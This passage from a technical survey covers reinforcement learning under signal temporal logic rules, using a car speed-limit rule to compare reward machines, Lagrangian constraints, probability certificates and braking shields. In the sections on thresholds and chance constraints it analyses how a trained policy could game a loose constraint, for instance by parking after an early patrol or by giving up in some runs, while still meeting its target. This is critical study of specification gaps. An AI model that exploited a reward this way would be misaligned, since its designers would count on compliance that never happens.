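An agent that forgets its past is hard to reward correctly. Aksaray and colleagues want to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula, but Q-learning needs a reward at every step. They use the log-sum-exp approximation to turn the minimum over all windows into a sum. For a formula that starts with G, the agent receives −exp(−β) after a window that satisfies the inner formula and −1 after one that violates it. They set β to 50, which makes the reward for satisfaction practically zero, so the total reward is essentially minus the number of violating windows.

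They claim that the best policy for this reward has a satisfaction probability within log(T − τ + 2)/β of the optimum, where T is the length of the mission. The proof assumes that maximising the expected sum is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of the sum. That holds when every run turns out the same way, but not when outcomes are random. Suppose the car has only two policies to choose from:

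- Under the first, it keeps the rule in nine trips out of ten, and in the tenth it speeds for 25 readings in a row, which makes 20 bad windows.
- Under the second, it speeds for exactly six readings in every trip, which makes one bad window each time.

The first policy averages two bad windows per trip and the second averages one, so the agent chooses the second. With T = 100, the claimed bound would guarantee a satisfaction probability of at least 0.81, but the actual probability is 0. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* repeats the argument for flags, with the same gap. The experiments suggest that the reward may still train good policies, but a designer cannot rely on the guarantee.

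Kalagarla and colleagues fix this by adding another flag, which records whether the whole formula is so far undecided, satisfied or violated. For a formula that starts with G, "violated" is permanent. A single reward of 1 at the end of a satisfying run then turns the problem into an ordinary CMDP, as the one-off cost for reaching 6 did with the counter. Their policies can also depend on the step number, which provides the missing information about the time left.

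### Clocks and copies

Flags count steps, so they rely on readings at regular intervals. If readings arrive 0.7 seconds apart and then 0.3, a five-second deadline is no longer a fixed number of steps. A timed automaton handles irregular readings with one or more clocks that advance in real time. A transition between its internal states, called locations, can depend on a clock and can reset it to zero. For a five-second deadline on the car, the automaton would start a clock when the speed first exceeds L and move to a location called "broken" if the clock passes five seconds without a legal reading.

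Bozkurt and colleagues build their reward machines from automata of this type. Their method accepts any STL formula, including deeply nested ones, whereas the flags cover only simple windows inside one outer G or F. Each automaton has a single clock but can split into copies, all of which must succeed. Splitting lets it handle a rule like φ, in which each reading above the limit creates a new deadline. One copy keeps watching for further violations of the limit, while the other starts its clock at zero and waits for the return. The agent's memory is a list of these copies, each with its clock and location. Together with the ordinary state, this list has the Markov property, so standard learning algorithms apply.

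The copies in the list also carry weights that sum to 1. When a copy splits, its two successors each get half its weight. Near the edge of a region, the artificial noise mentioned earlier causes the weight to be divided between "inside" and "outside".

Their worked example has the same form as the speed rule. An agent moves along a line and must eventually reach a target region from 3 to 5. From then on, whenever it leaves the region, it must return within one time unit. "Outside the region" corresponds to "above 30 m/s". The agent itself declares when the "from then on" part begins. This choice doesn't arise for φ, which applies from step 0.

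Four locations matter after that declaration. "Watching" and "kept" are accepting locations, which earn reward. "Waiting" means that a clock is running and "broken" means that a deadline has passed, and neither earns reward. The reward at each step, r, is 0.1 times the weight in accepting locations.

| Time since last reading | Position | Counts as inside | Watching | Waiting | Kept | Broken | Reward |
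|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.4 | – | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | 3.1 | 60% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 5.0 | 50% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 100% | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

In the first row the agent makes its declaration, and all the weight moves to "watching" regardless of the position.

At 3.1 the agent is just inside the region. The case where it counts as inside gets a weight of 0.6, which stays in "watching". The case where it counts as outside gets the other 0.4, of which 0.2 returns to "watching" and 0.2 goes to starting a clock.

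At 5.0 the agent is exactly on the edge. Of the 0.8 weight that was watching, 0.4 counts as a departure, so a second clock starts with weight 0.2 and 0.6 is left watching. The first clock reads 0.9, which is still in time. Half of its 0.2 weight counts as a return and moves to "kept", and the other half is still waiting.

At 3.8 the agent is well inside. The second clock reads 0.3, so its 0.2 moves to "kept". The first clock reads 1.2, which is too late, so the 0.1 still pending on it moves to "broken" and stays there.

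The agent was inside the region or on its edge at the last three readings, so it broke no rule, yet it has lost a tenth of its future reward. The noise is meant to have this effect, because small errors at 3.1 and 5.0 could have hidden an absence of more than one time unit. To get the full reward, the agent has to keep away from the edges.

### What a return of 1 proves

The rewards follow a scheme from earlier work on temporal logic. Accepting locations give a reward of r and discount future rewards by a factor of 1 − r. Other locations give no reward and discount by 1 − r². An agent that receives r at every step has a discounted return of 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy with an expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

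The converse is false, and for the speed rule the difference is large. Without noise, if the car speeds for a single reading, which φ allows, half the weight starts waiting, so the reward for that step is r/2 and the return can no longer reach 1. A return of 1 therefore proves that the car never exceeds the limit. The reason for having the rule is to permit five readings over the limit, and a return of 1 can't show whether a policy that uses them satisfies φ.

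A return close to 1 is also weak evidence that a car always obeys the speed limit. With r = 0.01, a car that stays within the limit for 500 steps and then speeds forever collects 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993 before it starts speeding.

The paper's description implies that sharing weight also makes the reward penalize a violation in the first burst far more than one in any later burst, although φ treats them alike. Each reading above the limit halves the weight that is still watching. If the first burst breaks the rule, with six readings in a row, the car loses half its reward. After a permitted burst of five readings, 1/32 of the weight is still watching, and once the car slows down, the other 31/32 moves to "kept", where later readings cannot change it. If the car then breaks the rule, it loses at most about 3% of its reward. A single counter that stays at 6 does not have this bias.

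### Reward machines against stacks and recurrent networks

Bozkurt and colleagues tested their machines on a cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand, five environments from Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. They replaced the usual rewards with an STL formula about one horizontal position x, rescaled so that the same formula suited all five. The simpler version of the task requires the agent to reach x > 3, later reach x < −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. The full version also requires the agent to be back between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after every visit to either target.

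All the agents learned for 400,000 steps with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for training neural networks to act, using five random seeds. The baselines were three networks that received the last 5, 50 or 500 positions, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to carry over from one step to the next. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the last 500 positions cover all of it.

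On the simpler task, the reward machines quickly reached 100% satisfaction and beat the baselines everywhere except on the Fetch robot arm, where the baselines did about as well. With the deadline, the baselines did much worse, while the reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal rates. A version without the artificial noise satisfied the formula about as often, but usually by smaller margins.

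The failure of the 500-position stack agrees with Ikemoto and Ushio's finding that a network can have the whole history and still not learn to use it. But some of the reward machines' advantage may come from their reward rather than their memory. The reward machines provided both, while the baselines trained on the robustness of the run so far, a reward with the weaknesses described earlier. Giving the baselines either the same reward or the same memory as the reward machines would have separated the two effects.

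In their experiments, Bozkurt and colleagues also departed from the theory by using PPO's default discount factor of 0.99 in every location instead of the two different discounts. With r = 0.01, the theoretical discount while a copy is waiting is 0.9999, so a 30-step wait would reduce the value of later rewards by 0.3%. At 0.99, the same wait reduces it by 26%, which gives the agent a reason to avoid open deadlines even when it can meet them. The reported satisfaction rates don't depend on this, because they come from checking the formula directly on 100 test runs.

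### Short formulas inside a hand-written machine

Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) say in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that automatic translation from logic tends to produce large machines that are hard to read. They instead write a small reward machine by hand and use short STL formulas as the events that move it from one state to the next. In their motorway simulation, one such event occurs when the car has been too close to another vehicle for eleven readings in a row. They keep formulas with a horizon of 100 steps for evaluation after training, because robustness measured on an unfinished run is a poor predictor of the final result for a long formula.

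One test used a grid world where the agent had to fetch a key and then open a door. On the largest grid, the agent with the machine earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for an ordinary agent, over five training runs each. On a smaller 7 × 7 grid, the two did equally well. As in the work of Bozkurt and colleagues, the machine supplied rewards as well as memory.

For the speed rule, the event would be G[0,5](v > L), six readings in a row above the limit, and the machine would need only the states "fine" and "broken". That is enough to reward the car correctly, but not enough for it to choose its actions, since it also has to know how close it is to the sixth reading. Gómez Ruiz and colleagues suggest showing the agent the event's robustness over the most recent readings. Here that doesn't help. Take two cars with these last six readings:

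- 29, 31, 31, 31, 31, 31
- 31, 31, 31, 31, 29, 31

Both cars are at 31 m/s, but the first must slow down now and the second can wait four more readings. The robustness of the event is 29 − 30 = −1 for both, because it depends on the lowest reading and not on when that reading came. To tell the cars apart, the designer would have to add the counter's values to the machine as extra states.

### When one counter is enough

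During a burst of five readings above 30, Bozkurt and colleagues' list contains five running clocks, one for each reading. The agent needs only the oldest clock, because a legal reading meets all five deadlines at once, and until one comes, the oldest deadline is always the next to expire.

For this to work, every trigger must require the same response, and the window must start at 0 so that a response counts for the newest trigger as well as the oldest. The trigger doesn't have to be the opposite of the response. If the rule were v > 35 → F[0,5](v ≤ 30), the counter would start at the first reading above 35, keep running while the speed was between 30 and 35, and stop at the first reading of 30 or below. This rule has no equivalent of φ's short form, but its counter is no larger.

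The deadline in the five Gymnasium tasks also meets both conditions. Any return to the centre counts as the response to every earlier visit to a target, so a single clock would have been enough. The experiments show that the list of copies works, but they don't test it on rules that require more than one clock.

Such a rule arises when the window starts later. Suppose that after every reading above 30, the car must be at 25 or below at some point three to five steps later:

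G[0,K]( v > 30 → F[3,5](v ≤ 25) )

If the car is above 30 m/s at steps 1 and 4 and at 24 m/s at step 5, the step 5 reading satisfies the obligation triggered at step 1, four steps earlier. The obligation triggered at step 4 stays open because only one step has passed. Resetting a single counter at step 5 would lose the second obligation.

A rule with an exact delay needs the most memory, as it did for the history-dependent rewards of Bacchus and colleagues. A response due exactly five steps after the trigger takes 2⁵ = 32 memory values. The table compares the memory needed for several rules, with one reading per step. Each count includes one value for a rule that is already broken.

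| Rule, required at every step | What the agent must remember | Memory values |
|---|---|---|
| v ≤ 30 | only whether the rule is broken | 2 |
| The speed rule φ | readings since the last legal one | 7 |
| v > 35 → F[0,5](v ≤ 30) | age of the oldest open trigger | 7 |
| v > 35 → F[0,30](v ≤ 30) | age of the oldest open trigger | 32 |
| Two independent rules like φ | one counter for each | 37 |
| v > 30 → F[5,5](v ≤ 30) | which of the last 5 readings were triggers | 33 |
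| v > 30 → F[30,30](v ≤ 30) | which of the last 30 readings were triggers | about 1.07 billion |

Memory grows in proportion to the deadline with a single counter, but it can double with every extra step when obligations are tracked separately. For the case in the last row, a list of clocks is far better than a table with a billion rows, because the list never has more than 30 open entries and a neural network can take them as inputs.

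If readings can come at any moment, even the list has no fixed limit, because any number of triggers can fall within one window. Bozkurt and colleagues cap it at 50 entries and count any further obligation as already failed, so its weight is lost. The cap is conservative, but an agent with many deadlines open at once can lose reward for obligations it later meets. The researchers call this finite capacity a fundamental limitation of their method and suggest merging clocks with similar values into intervals.

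## How can an agent maximise reward subject to the rule?

A parked car is certain to satisfy the speed rule φ, so an agent whose only goal is to satisfy it need not move. The designer usually has another goal, such as covering as much distance as possible without breaking the rule.

### The formula as the goal or as a limit

Some methods make the formula the whole objective, which works when the formula describes everything the agent should do, such as visiting two regions in turn. Bozkurt and colleagues, for example, train their agents to maximise the probability of satisfying the formula.

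Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026), in *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, maximise robustness instead. They arrange short STL formulas in a tree, which specifies whether the formulas must hold in sequence, at the same time or as alternatives. At each step, the agent's main reward is the change in the tree's robustness over the run so far. If that score goes from −5 to −3, −4 and then 1, the rewards without discounting are 2, −1 and 5. The agent gets feedback at every step, but the total reward of 6 depends only on the first and last scores. The score can never recover after a safety violation, so they add a separate penalty for each step that breaks a safety condition.

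They prove that the expected return gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability. They also warn that the bound is loose in random environments, where a policy like the earlier erratic one can get the best expected score because its wide margins when it succeeds offset its failures.

Other methods maximise a separate reward and treat the formula as a constraint. Some limit the probability of breaking the formula, and others limit an expected sum of penalties. These two kinds of limit can allow very different behaviour.

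### How the multiplier finds its value

Most of these methods use Lagrangian relaxation, the formal name for the self-adjusting penalty λ that algorithms use for cost budgets:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ( C(π) − d )

Here J(π) is the policy's expected reward, C(π) its expected cost and d the budget. With a one-off cost when the counter reaches six, C(π) is exactly the probability of breaking the speed rule. While the multiplier λ is fixed, the agent can maximise L with any standard algorithm. After each update of the policy, the multiplier changes too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual rule:

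λ ← max( 0, λ + α(Ĉ − d) )

where Ĉ is the measured cost and α is a step size.

Suppose the car can choose only between the cautious and reckless policies from before. The cautious policy covers 100 km and never breaks the rule. The reckless one covers 130 km but breaks the rule in 2% of trips, and the limit is 1%. With λ = 0, the agent picks the reckless policy. Its violation rate is 0.01 over the limit, so with α = 1,000 each update raises λ by 10. After 150 updates λ reaches 1,500 and the policies tie, because 130 − 0.02 × 1,500 = 100. If λ rises any further, the agent switches to the cautious policy, which is 0.01 under the limit, so λ falls again. The agent then keeps switching between the two policies.

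The best solution is to toss a coin before each trip, which gives an average of 115 km with violations in exactly 1% of trips. At λ = 1,500 the Lagrangian has the same value, 100 + 1,500 × 0.01 = 115. Mathematicians call this agreement a zero duality gap, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) gives it as the reason why the approach converges to the optimal policy with unlimited data. But equal values don't make the agent's final policy optimal. That policy is either too slow or over the limit, and only an average over many updates has the right mixture. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* notes that such constraints generally require policies that choose some actions at random.

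### Two critics and a head start

In 2022, Ikemoto and Ushio applied Lagrangian relaxation to STL constraints with neural networks, which can handle continuous positions and speeds. Their model, the τ-CMDP, adds a second reward to the τ-MDP, whose state includes recent history. One reward measures performance, such as low fuel use, and the other comes from the formula. The constraint is that the expected discounted sum of the formula's rewards is at least a threshold l.

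Their agent has an actor, a network that picks actions, and two critics, networks that predict the future sum of each reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The robot acts and stores what happened, with both rewards, in a memory of the latest 100,000 steps.
2. Both critics learn from a random sample of that memory.
3. The actor moves towards actions for which the performance critic's prediction plus λ times the formula critic's prediction is higher.
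4. The multiplier λ rises if the formula critic predicts a sum below l from the starting states, and otherwise falls.

Separate critics are useful because λ keeps changing. A single critic for the combined reward would be out of date after every change, but two predictions can be recombined immediately using the new λ. The fourth step also needs the prediction for the formula on its own. Ikemoto and Ushio set λ's learning rate to a thirtieth of the networks'.

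An untrained robot rarely satisfies a long formula by chance, but it can save fuel immediately by standing still. Ikemoto and Ushio therefore added a pre-training phase. For the first 300,000 of 600,000 steps, the actor ignores fuel and learns only from the formula's reward. It then switches to the combined objective. By then, its memory is full of recent attempts to satisfy the formula.

They tested the method on the two-wheeled robot whose memory they had reduced to flags. The robot drives in a 4-by-4-unit square, moves at most 0.1 units per step, and has to use little fuel and stay inside the square. One formula requires it to patrol two regions, and the other to stay in either of them. They trained the robot with ten random seeds in each setting.

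| | Patrol | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | G[0,900]( F[0,99] region 1 ∧ F[0,99] region 2 ) | F[0,450]( G[0,49] region 1 ∨ G[0,49] region 2 ) |
| States of history (τ) | 100 | 50 |
| Length of a run | 1,000 steps | 500 steps |
| Threshold l | −40 | 35 |
| Without pre-training | approached the threshold only slowly | stayed far below the threshold |
| With pre-training | approached the threshold fairly quickly | approached the threshold |

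Without pre-training, the patrolling robot's multiplier grew so large that the formula's reward dominated the fuel reward. In the other task, the robot kept its fuel reward high but never learned to meet the constraint. In both tasks, the share of runs that satisfied the formula rose with the formula's reward.

These results come from soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages varied actions. On the patrol task, Ikemoto and Ushio also tried deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which remained far below the threshold, and TD3, a modified version of DDPG, which exceeded the threshold as SAC did.

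Ikemoto and Ushio attribute the difference to double Q-learning, which SAC and TD3 use and DDPG does not. An actor tends to pick actions whose value its critic overestimates. Double Q-learning trains two copies of each critic and uses the lower prediction. When Ikemoto and Ushio removed it from SAC, the robot did well in pre-training but got worse at satisfying the formula once fuel entered the objective. This result supports their explanation better than the comparison with DDPG, which differs from SAC in other ways too. Overestimation is especially harmful under a constraint, because when the formula critic's predictions are too high, the multiplier is adjusted as if the constraint were already met.

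### The missing logarithm

The formula's reward comes from Aksaray and colleagues. For a rule that starts with G, the reward is −1 for each window that breaks the inner formula and almost 0 for each window that satisfies it. The reward's derivation has the same gap as before.

Ikemoto and Ushio start from satisfaction probability, which is the expected minimum of the windows' values (1 for satisfied, 0 for broken), and replace the minimum with its log-sum-exp approximation:

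E[ −(1/β) log Σ exp(−β · value) ]

They then drop the logarithm because it is strictly increasing. That step is valid for a single run but not inside an expectation.

Take two policies for the patrol task, which has 901 windows. Policy A breaks one window in every run. Policy B breaks ten windows in 20% of runs and none in the rest. Ikemoto and Ushio set β to 100. Ignoring discounting, the scores are:

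| | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction probability | 0 | 0.8 | B |
| Score with the logarithm | 0.00 | 0.74 | B |
| Score without the logarithm | −1 | −2 | A |

With the logarithm, a run with ten broken windows scores −0.02 and a run with one scores 0, so both count as failures. Without the logarithm, the first run is ten times as bad as the second. The agent prefers policy A, which never satisfies the formula, and a threshold of −1.5 would accept A and reject B. The constraint therefore limits the expected number of broken windows, with later ones discounted, rather than the probability of breaking the formula.

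### What a threshold of −40 allows

With γ = 0.99, a broken window counts less towards the patrol task's threshold of −40 the later it occurs in a run, so the threshold is not a fixed allowance of 40 broken windows.

A window covers the latest 100 states. At step 0 only one state exists, so Ikemoto and Ushio fill the window with copies of it. The robot starts outside both regions, so this window counts as violating the rule, as does every later window until the robot has visited both regions. But under the formula itself, the robot has until step 99 to make these first visits.

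From the centre of its starting area, the robot needs at least 33 steps to touch both regions, even ignoring the time it takes to turn. These unavoidable steps cost

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... + 0.99³² = (1 − 0.99³³)/0.01 ≈ 28.2

That leaves 11.8 for the rest of the run. A broken window at step 100 lowers the total by 0.37, but one at step 500 lowers it by less than 0.007. Breaking every window from step 213 to the end would lower it by less than 11.8 altogether. The robot could therefore patrol properly at first, leave region 1 for the last time at step 113, drive to region 2 and stay parked there. Its total would be −39.98, which satisfies the constraint, yet it would break the formula in every run. It would also save fuel, which the other reward encourages.

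The same threshold rejects some policies that always satisfy the formula. If a robot takes 60 steps to visit both regions and then patrols perfectly, its total is about −45.3.

The threshold for the second formula has similar problems. The agent receives almost 1 for each window in which it has stayed in one region for 50 steps. A single such stay satisfies the formula but earns less than 1, far below the threshold of 35. A robot that stays in a region from step 31 onward earns about 44. If it did this in 80% of runs and failed in the rest, it would still average just above 35.

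The parked patroller is a worst case, and Ikemoto and Ushio's trained robots satisfied the formula more often as their reward rose. Ikemoto and Ushio fairly describe l as a setting for adjusting how cautiously the agent learns. A designer who wanted to limit the probability of a violation could start counting at step 99, drop the discount and set the threshold to −δ. The expected number of windows that violate the formula would then be at most about δ, and so would the probability of any violation.

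Filling the window with copies also affects the speed rule. If the car starts at 31 m/s, its first window contains six readings of 31 m/s, and the agent immediately incurs a penalty for a violation. Starting the counter at 1 avoids this.

### Expected sums in a newer method

PPO-LTL (Zhang et al., 2026) also limits an expected discounted sum of costs. Its rules are written in linear temporal logic. An automaton for each rule tracks the run and outputs a cost when the agent breaks that rule, with larger costs for more serious rules. The algorithm gives each rule its own multiplier, but the theory sets a single limit on the weighted sum of costs across all rules, so keeping one rule well can offset breaking another.

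The theorem for PPO-LTL shows that training settles near a stationary point, where small changes to the policy and the multiplier no longer help much, but it does not show that the final policy is within budget.

Zhang and colleagues report consistent reductions in violations, but their results in ZonesEnv, a simulated world with coloured zones, don't support this. Unconstrained PPO hit the walls in 3.7% of cases, compared with 4.3% and 4.7% for two versions of PPO-LTL. The differences are well within the variation between the three training runs. The multipliers ended at 0.0048 and 0.0018, so a cost of 1 barely influenced the policy. Wall collisions also only indirectly measure compliance with the temporal rules.

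### Constraining the probability itself

Kalagarla and colleagues put satisfaction probability in the constraint a year before Ikemoto and Ushio. Their agent minimises an objective, such as the effort of moving, while satisfying the formula with at least a chosen probability p. They give an undiscounted reward of 1 at the end of each run that satisfies the formula, so the expected reward equals the probability of satisfying it.

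They treat training as a game between two players. One player picks a policy and the other picks the multiplier, up to a maximum B. Each round has three steps:

1. For the current multiplier, Q-learning finds a policy that is nearly the best for the combined cost.
2. The algorithm runs this policy 5,000 times and records how often it takes each action in each state at each step.
3. It compares the measured satisfaction probability with p and raises or lowers the multiplier.

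After the last round, the algorithm averages the recorded frequencies over all rounds and builds a policy that takes each action in those proportions. This solves the problem of the agent that alternated between cautious and reckless driving, because the averaged policy can mix the two.

Kalagarla and colleagues prove that the final policy comes close to both the required probability and the lowest possible cost. The remaining error shrinks with more rounds, better estimates and a larger B. The guarantee assumes that some policy meets the constraint and that Q-learning nearly solves each round. The error bound is loose for moderate values of B. In the first test below, one of its terms is 40/B, so B must be at least 4,000 to bring that term down to 0.01. But a larger B also magnifies errors in the estimated frequencies.

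The tests used small grids, where the robot moved as intended 93% of the time. In the first test, it had to reach a corner within seven steps and stay there for one more. In the second, it had to visit each of two squares at least once in every three consecutive steps. Each final policy was measured over 10,000 runs.

| Task | Required probability | Measured probability | Average cost | Reported lowest cost |
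|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 0.5 | 0.501 | 6.284 | 5.881 |
| Reach the corner | 0.9 | 0.897 | 7.589 | 7.494 |
| Patrol two squares | 0.7 | 0.702 | 17.215 | 16.875 |

The measured probabilities match the required ones to the precision that 10,000 runs allow. The shortfall of 0.003 in the second row is about the size of the sampling error.

The reported costs are inconsistent, however. Resting costs nothing in this grid, and a robot that always rests never reaches the corner. If the robot followed the policy from the second row in five runs out of nine and rested throughout the other four, it would succeed with probability 0.9 × 5/9 = 0.5, at an average cost of 7.494 × 5/9 ≈ 4.16. The lowest cost for the first row can therefore be at most about 4.16, but Kalagarla and colleagues report 5.881. Either one of the figures or the stated cost of resting must be wrong, so the claim that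 the learned policy was within 6.8% of the optimum is unreliable for that row.

Giving up in some runs is another way to exploit a tolerated failure rate, like the deliberate violations under chance constraints.

### Aiming for the highest probability possible

A designer may not know which probability is achievable. In *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay*, Shah, Voloshin and colleagues (2024) instead look for the policy that earns the most reward among those with the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula. If traffic prevented any policy from keeping the speed rule in more than 97% of trips, they would choose a policy that kept it in 97% over one that kept it in 96%, however much farther the car travelled under the second.

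This version doesn't need a multiplier that moves up and down. The agent maximises the ordinary reward plus λ times a score for the formula, and λ only has to be large enough. Shah and colleagues prove that it is large enough when

λ > (R_max − R_min) / ( ε(1 − γ) )

where R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards per step, and ε is the gap in formula score between the best policies and all others. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, λ must be above 10,000. Designers rarely know ε, and there may be no gap at all, so Shah and colleagues choose λ by trial and error.

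CyclER addresses the same problem as with Ikemoto and Ushio's robot, that an agent may collect the easy reward and ignore the formula. It uses the automaton for the formula. Suppose the agent must keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region. Ordinarily it earns credit only after visiting all three. After a run, CyclER finds the route through the automaton on which the agent got furthest and gives partial credit for each step along it, so reaching red and then green earns two thirds of the credit. The agent can earn credit for each step only once per round, which stops it from repeating an easy part forever.

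In tests on three simulated tasks with five random seeds each, agents that used CyclER completed 1.8 to 2.6 rounds per run on average. Agents with the same combined objective but no partial credit completed none, although they earned more of the ordinary reward in all three tasks.

Changing λ had an abrupt effect in the simplest task. At 100 and 200, the agent completed no rounds on average. At 300, it completed 2.0, while its ordinary reward fell from 69.6 to 37.2. Little changed at 400. The choice between the cautious and reckless policies is similarly abrupt, since the agent's preference flips once λ passes a critical value.

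Shah and colleagues prove that, under assumptions such as the gap ε, CyclER keeps the probability of satisfying the formula approximately optimal, but the method doesn't guarantee any particular probability. In their experiments, they also count rounds in finite runs, whereas the formulas require the agent to continue forever.

### Probability limits without a multiplier

Mestres and colleagues extended a method that works without a multiplier. It could previously limit only expected cumulative cost, and their version can also limit probabilities. Let V be the probability of an unsafe run minus the tolerated probability δ, so the policy is within the limit when V ≤ 0. At each update, the method looks for the change ξ in the policy's parameters that is closest to the one that would improve reward fastest, subject to

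αV + ∇V · ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

Here ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest, and α and β are positive constants. When V is well below zero, the condition allows changes that increase the risk a little. At V = 0 it rules out any change that, to a first approximation, raises the risk, and above zero it requires a change that lowers the risk.

The method estimates ∇V from complete runs by checking which actions were more common in safe runs than in unsafe ones. It needs only one label per run, safe or unsafe, so a designer could use the speed rule directly, as long as the policy also receives the counter.

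In practice, the agent learns very little from a single verdict. Mestres and colleagues found that learning tended to stall with the probability form, possibly because the signal was so sparse, and they used a sum instead in all their experiments. In its basic form, each unsafe step adds 1 − δ/N to the sum and each safe step subtracts δ/N, where N is the number of steps in a run. If the expected sum is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of any unsafe step.

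That argument requires an undiscounted sum. Mestres and colleagues found that discounting worked better in training, and calculated how much it weakens the guarantee. Their humanoid robot made 500 decisions per run. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, for example, the constraint would guarantee only that no more than about 30% of runs are unsafe.

On a squatting task for the humanoid, the method led to fewer violations than a Lagrangian version of PPO, with very similar performance. PPO with a fixed penalty did about as well when the penalty was the right size, but that size depended heavily on the task. Mestres and colleagues say that their experiments do not meet some conditions of their theorems, and that the robots were safer in practice than the guarantees required.

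*ILCL* (2025), which learns temporal rules from demonstrations, deals with late verdicts in another way. It converts the verdict on a whole trajectory into a cost for individual states and actions, then uses a Lagrangian method.

### Certifying the probability before choosing a policy

None of these methods guarantees that the trained policy is strictly within a probability limit. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* gives this guarantee for environments with finitely many states. Its constraint limits the chance that the total discounted cost exceeds a budget d. The speed rule fits this form if the car incurs a cost of 1 when the counter first reaches six and 0 < d < γᴷ⁺⁵. Even the latest possible violation then exceeds the budget, so discounting does not change which runs count as violations.

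The method calculates the risk backwards from the end of the run. For the speed rule, let q(s, n, t) be the probability that the counter will have reached six by the end, given state s and counter n at step t. It is 1 if n is already six, and 0 if the run ends with a lower n. Otherwise

q(s, n, t) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, n′, t + 1)

where a is the policy's action, the sum covers every possible next state s′, and n′ is the new value of the counter.

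The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities P, so it estimates them from samples. At each step of the calculation, it uses the least favourable probabilities consistent with the data. This overestimates the risk, unless the samples were unusually misleading. This guarantee holds for every policy in the class at once, so the agent can look for the most rewarding policy whose certified risk is low enough without collecting new data for each candidate. If it finds none, it reports that the problem is unresolved.

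With high probability, the method returns a policy that satisfies the original limit with no added tolerance. This guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The agent must be able to sample any action in any state as often as it likes, which is realistic only in a simulator. It also needs a bound on the number of possible next states and a planner that can solve the remaining optimisation problem, which may be very slow.

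The number of samples required can also be very large, depending on ρ, the safety margin of the policy used for comparison. One part of the requirement grows as 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) for each state-action pair. When δ = 0.01, ρ must be smaller than 0.01. With ρ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this part is 4 million samples per state-action pair, ignoring constant factors.

The table shows what each method limits, and how much that tells a designer about the trained policy.

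| Method | What it bounds | What this means for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bozkurt and colleagues | neither | aims for the highest satisfaction probability |
| Krsmanović and Finkbeiner | neither | aims for high robustness; the return gives a loose lower bound on probability |
| Ikemoto and Ushio | expected sum | may break the formula in every run |
| Zhang and colleagues | expected sum | may still be over budget when training settles |
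| Kalagarla and colleagues | probability | close to the limit, for finitely many states |
| Shah and colleagues | neither | close to the highest achievable probability, if λ is large enough |
| Mestres and colleagues, theory | probability | within a margin of the limit, with high probability |
| Mestres and colleagues, experiments | expected sum | implies a limit on probability, which discounting weakens |
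| *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* | probability | within the limit, with high probability, for finitely many states |

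## How can the rule be kept during training?

A car that learns on a real road has to keep the speed rule φ from its first trip, before it has learned anything. A penalty cannot ensure this. The alternative is to check each action before the car carries it out, which requires knowing something in advance about how the car responds.

### Why penalties come too late

Li and Belta (2019), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions*, penalise an agent for breaking a formula, but point out that this doesn't prevent violations during training. The agent learns that a violating state is bad only by reaching it. A larger penalty doesn't help an untrained agent, which has no estimate of it yet. Lagrangian methods have the same weakness, because their multiplier rises only after the measured cost exceeds its limit.

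An agent that generalises well may need only a few violations to learn the rule, but learning can also take very many. In *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021) trained an ordinary Q-learning agent on a delivery task for 400,000 episodes and rewarded it only for completing the task. The agent eventually learned the task but completed it in only 35.8% of all episodes.

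### A braking shield for the speed rule

A shield changes an agent's proposed action when the action would make the rule impossible to keep. For the speed rule, the designer can work out the shield by hand.

Suppose full braking lowers the speed by b m/s per step. Let n be the counter, the number of consecutive readings above L up to and including the present one. If n is at least 1, the sixth reading of the burst is 6 − n steps away, and it has to be at or below L. Full braking can lower the speed by (6 − n)b in that time. The car can therefore still keep the rule exactly when

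v − L ≤ (6 − n)b

If the inequality fails, the sixth reading will be above L however hard the car brakes. If it holds, the car will keep the rule by braking fully from now on. When n is 0, the car is already within the limit.

The table gives the highest speed from which the car can still keep the rule, with L = 30 and b = 2. The last column allows for a disturbance, explained below.

| Reading above L | Highest speed, no disturbance | Highest speed, disturbance up to 0.5 m/s per step |
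|---|---|---|
| first | 40 | 37.5 |
| second | 38 | 36 |
| third | 36 | 34.5 |
| fourth | 34 | 33 |
| fifth | 32 | 31.5 |

The shield calculates the next speed and the next counter value for each proposed action, and replaces the action if the result would be over the limit in the table. If a is the change in speed during the step, the car may carry out the action when

a ≤ L + (5 − n)b − v

For example, at 34 m/s on the third reading, the right-hand side is 30 + 4 − 34 = 0, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it holds, the fourth reading is also 34 and the right-hand side becomes −2, so the car has to brake fully. The next two readings are 32 and 30, and the burst ends just in time.

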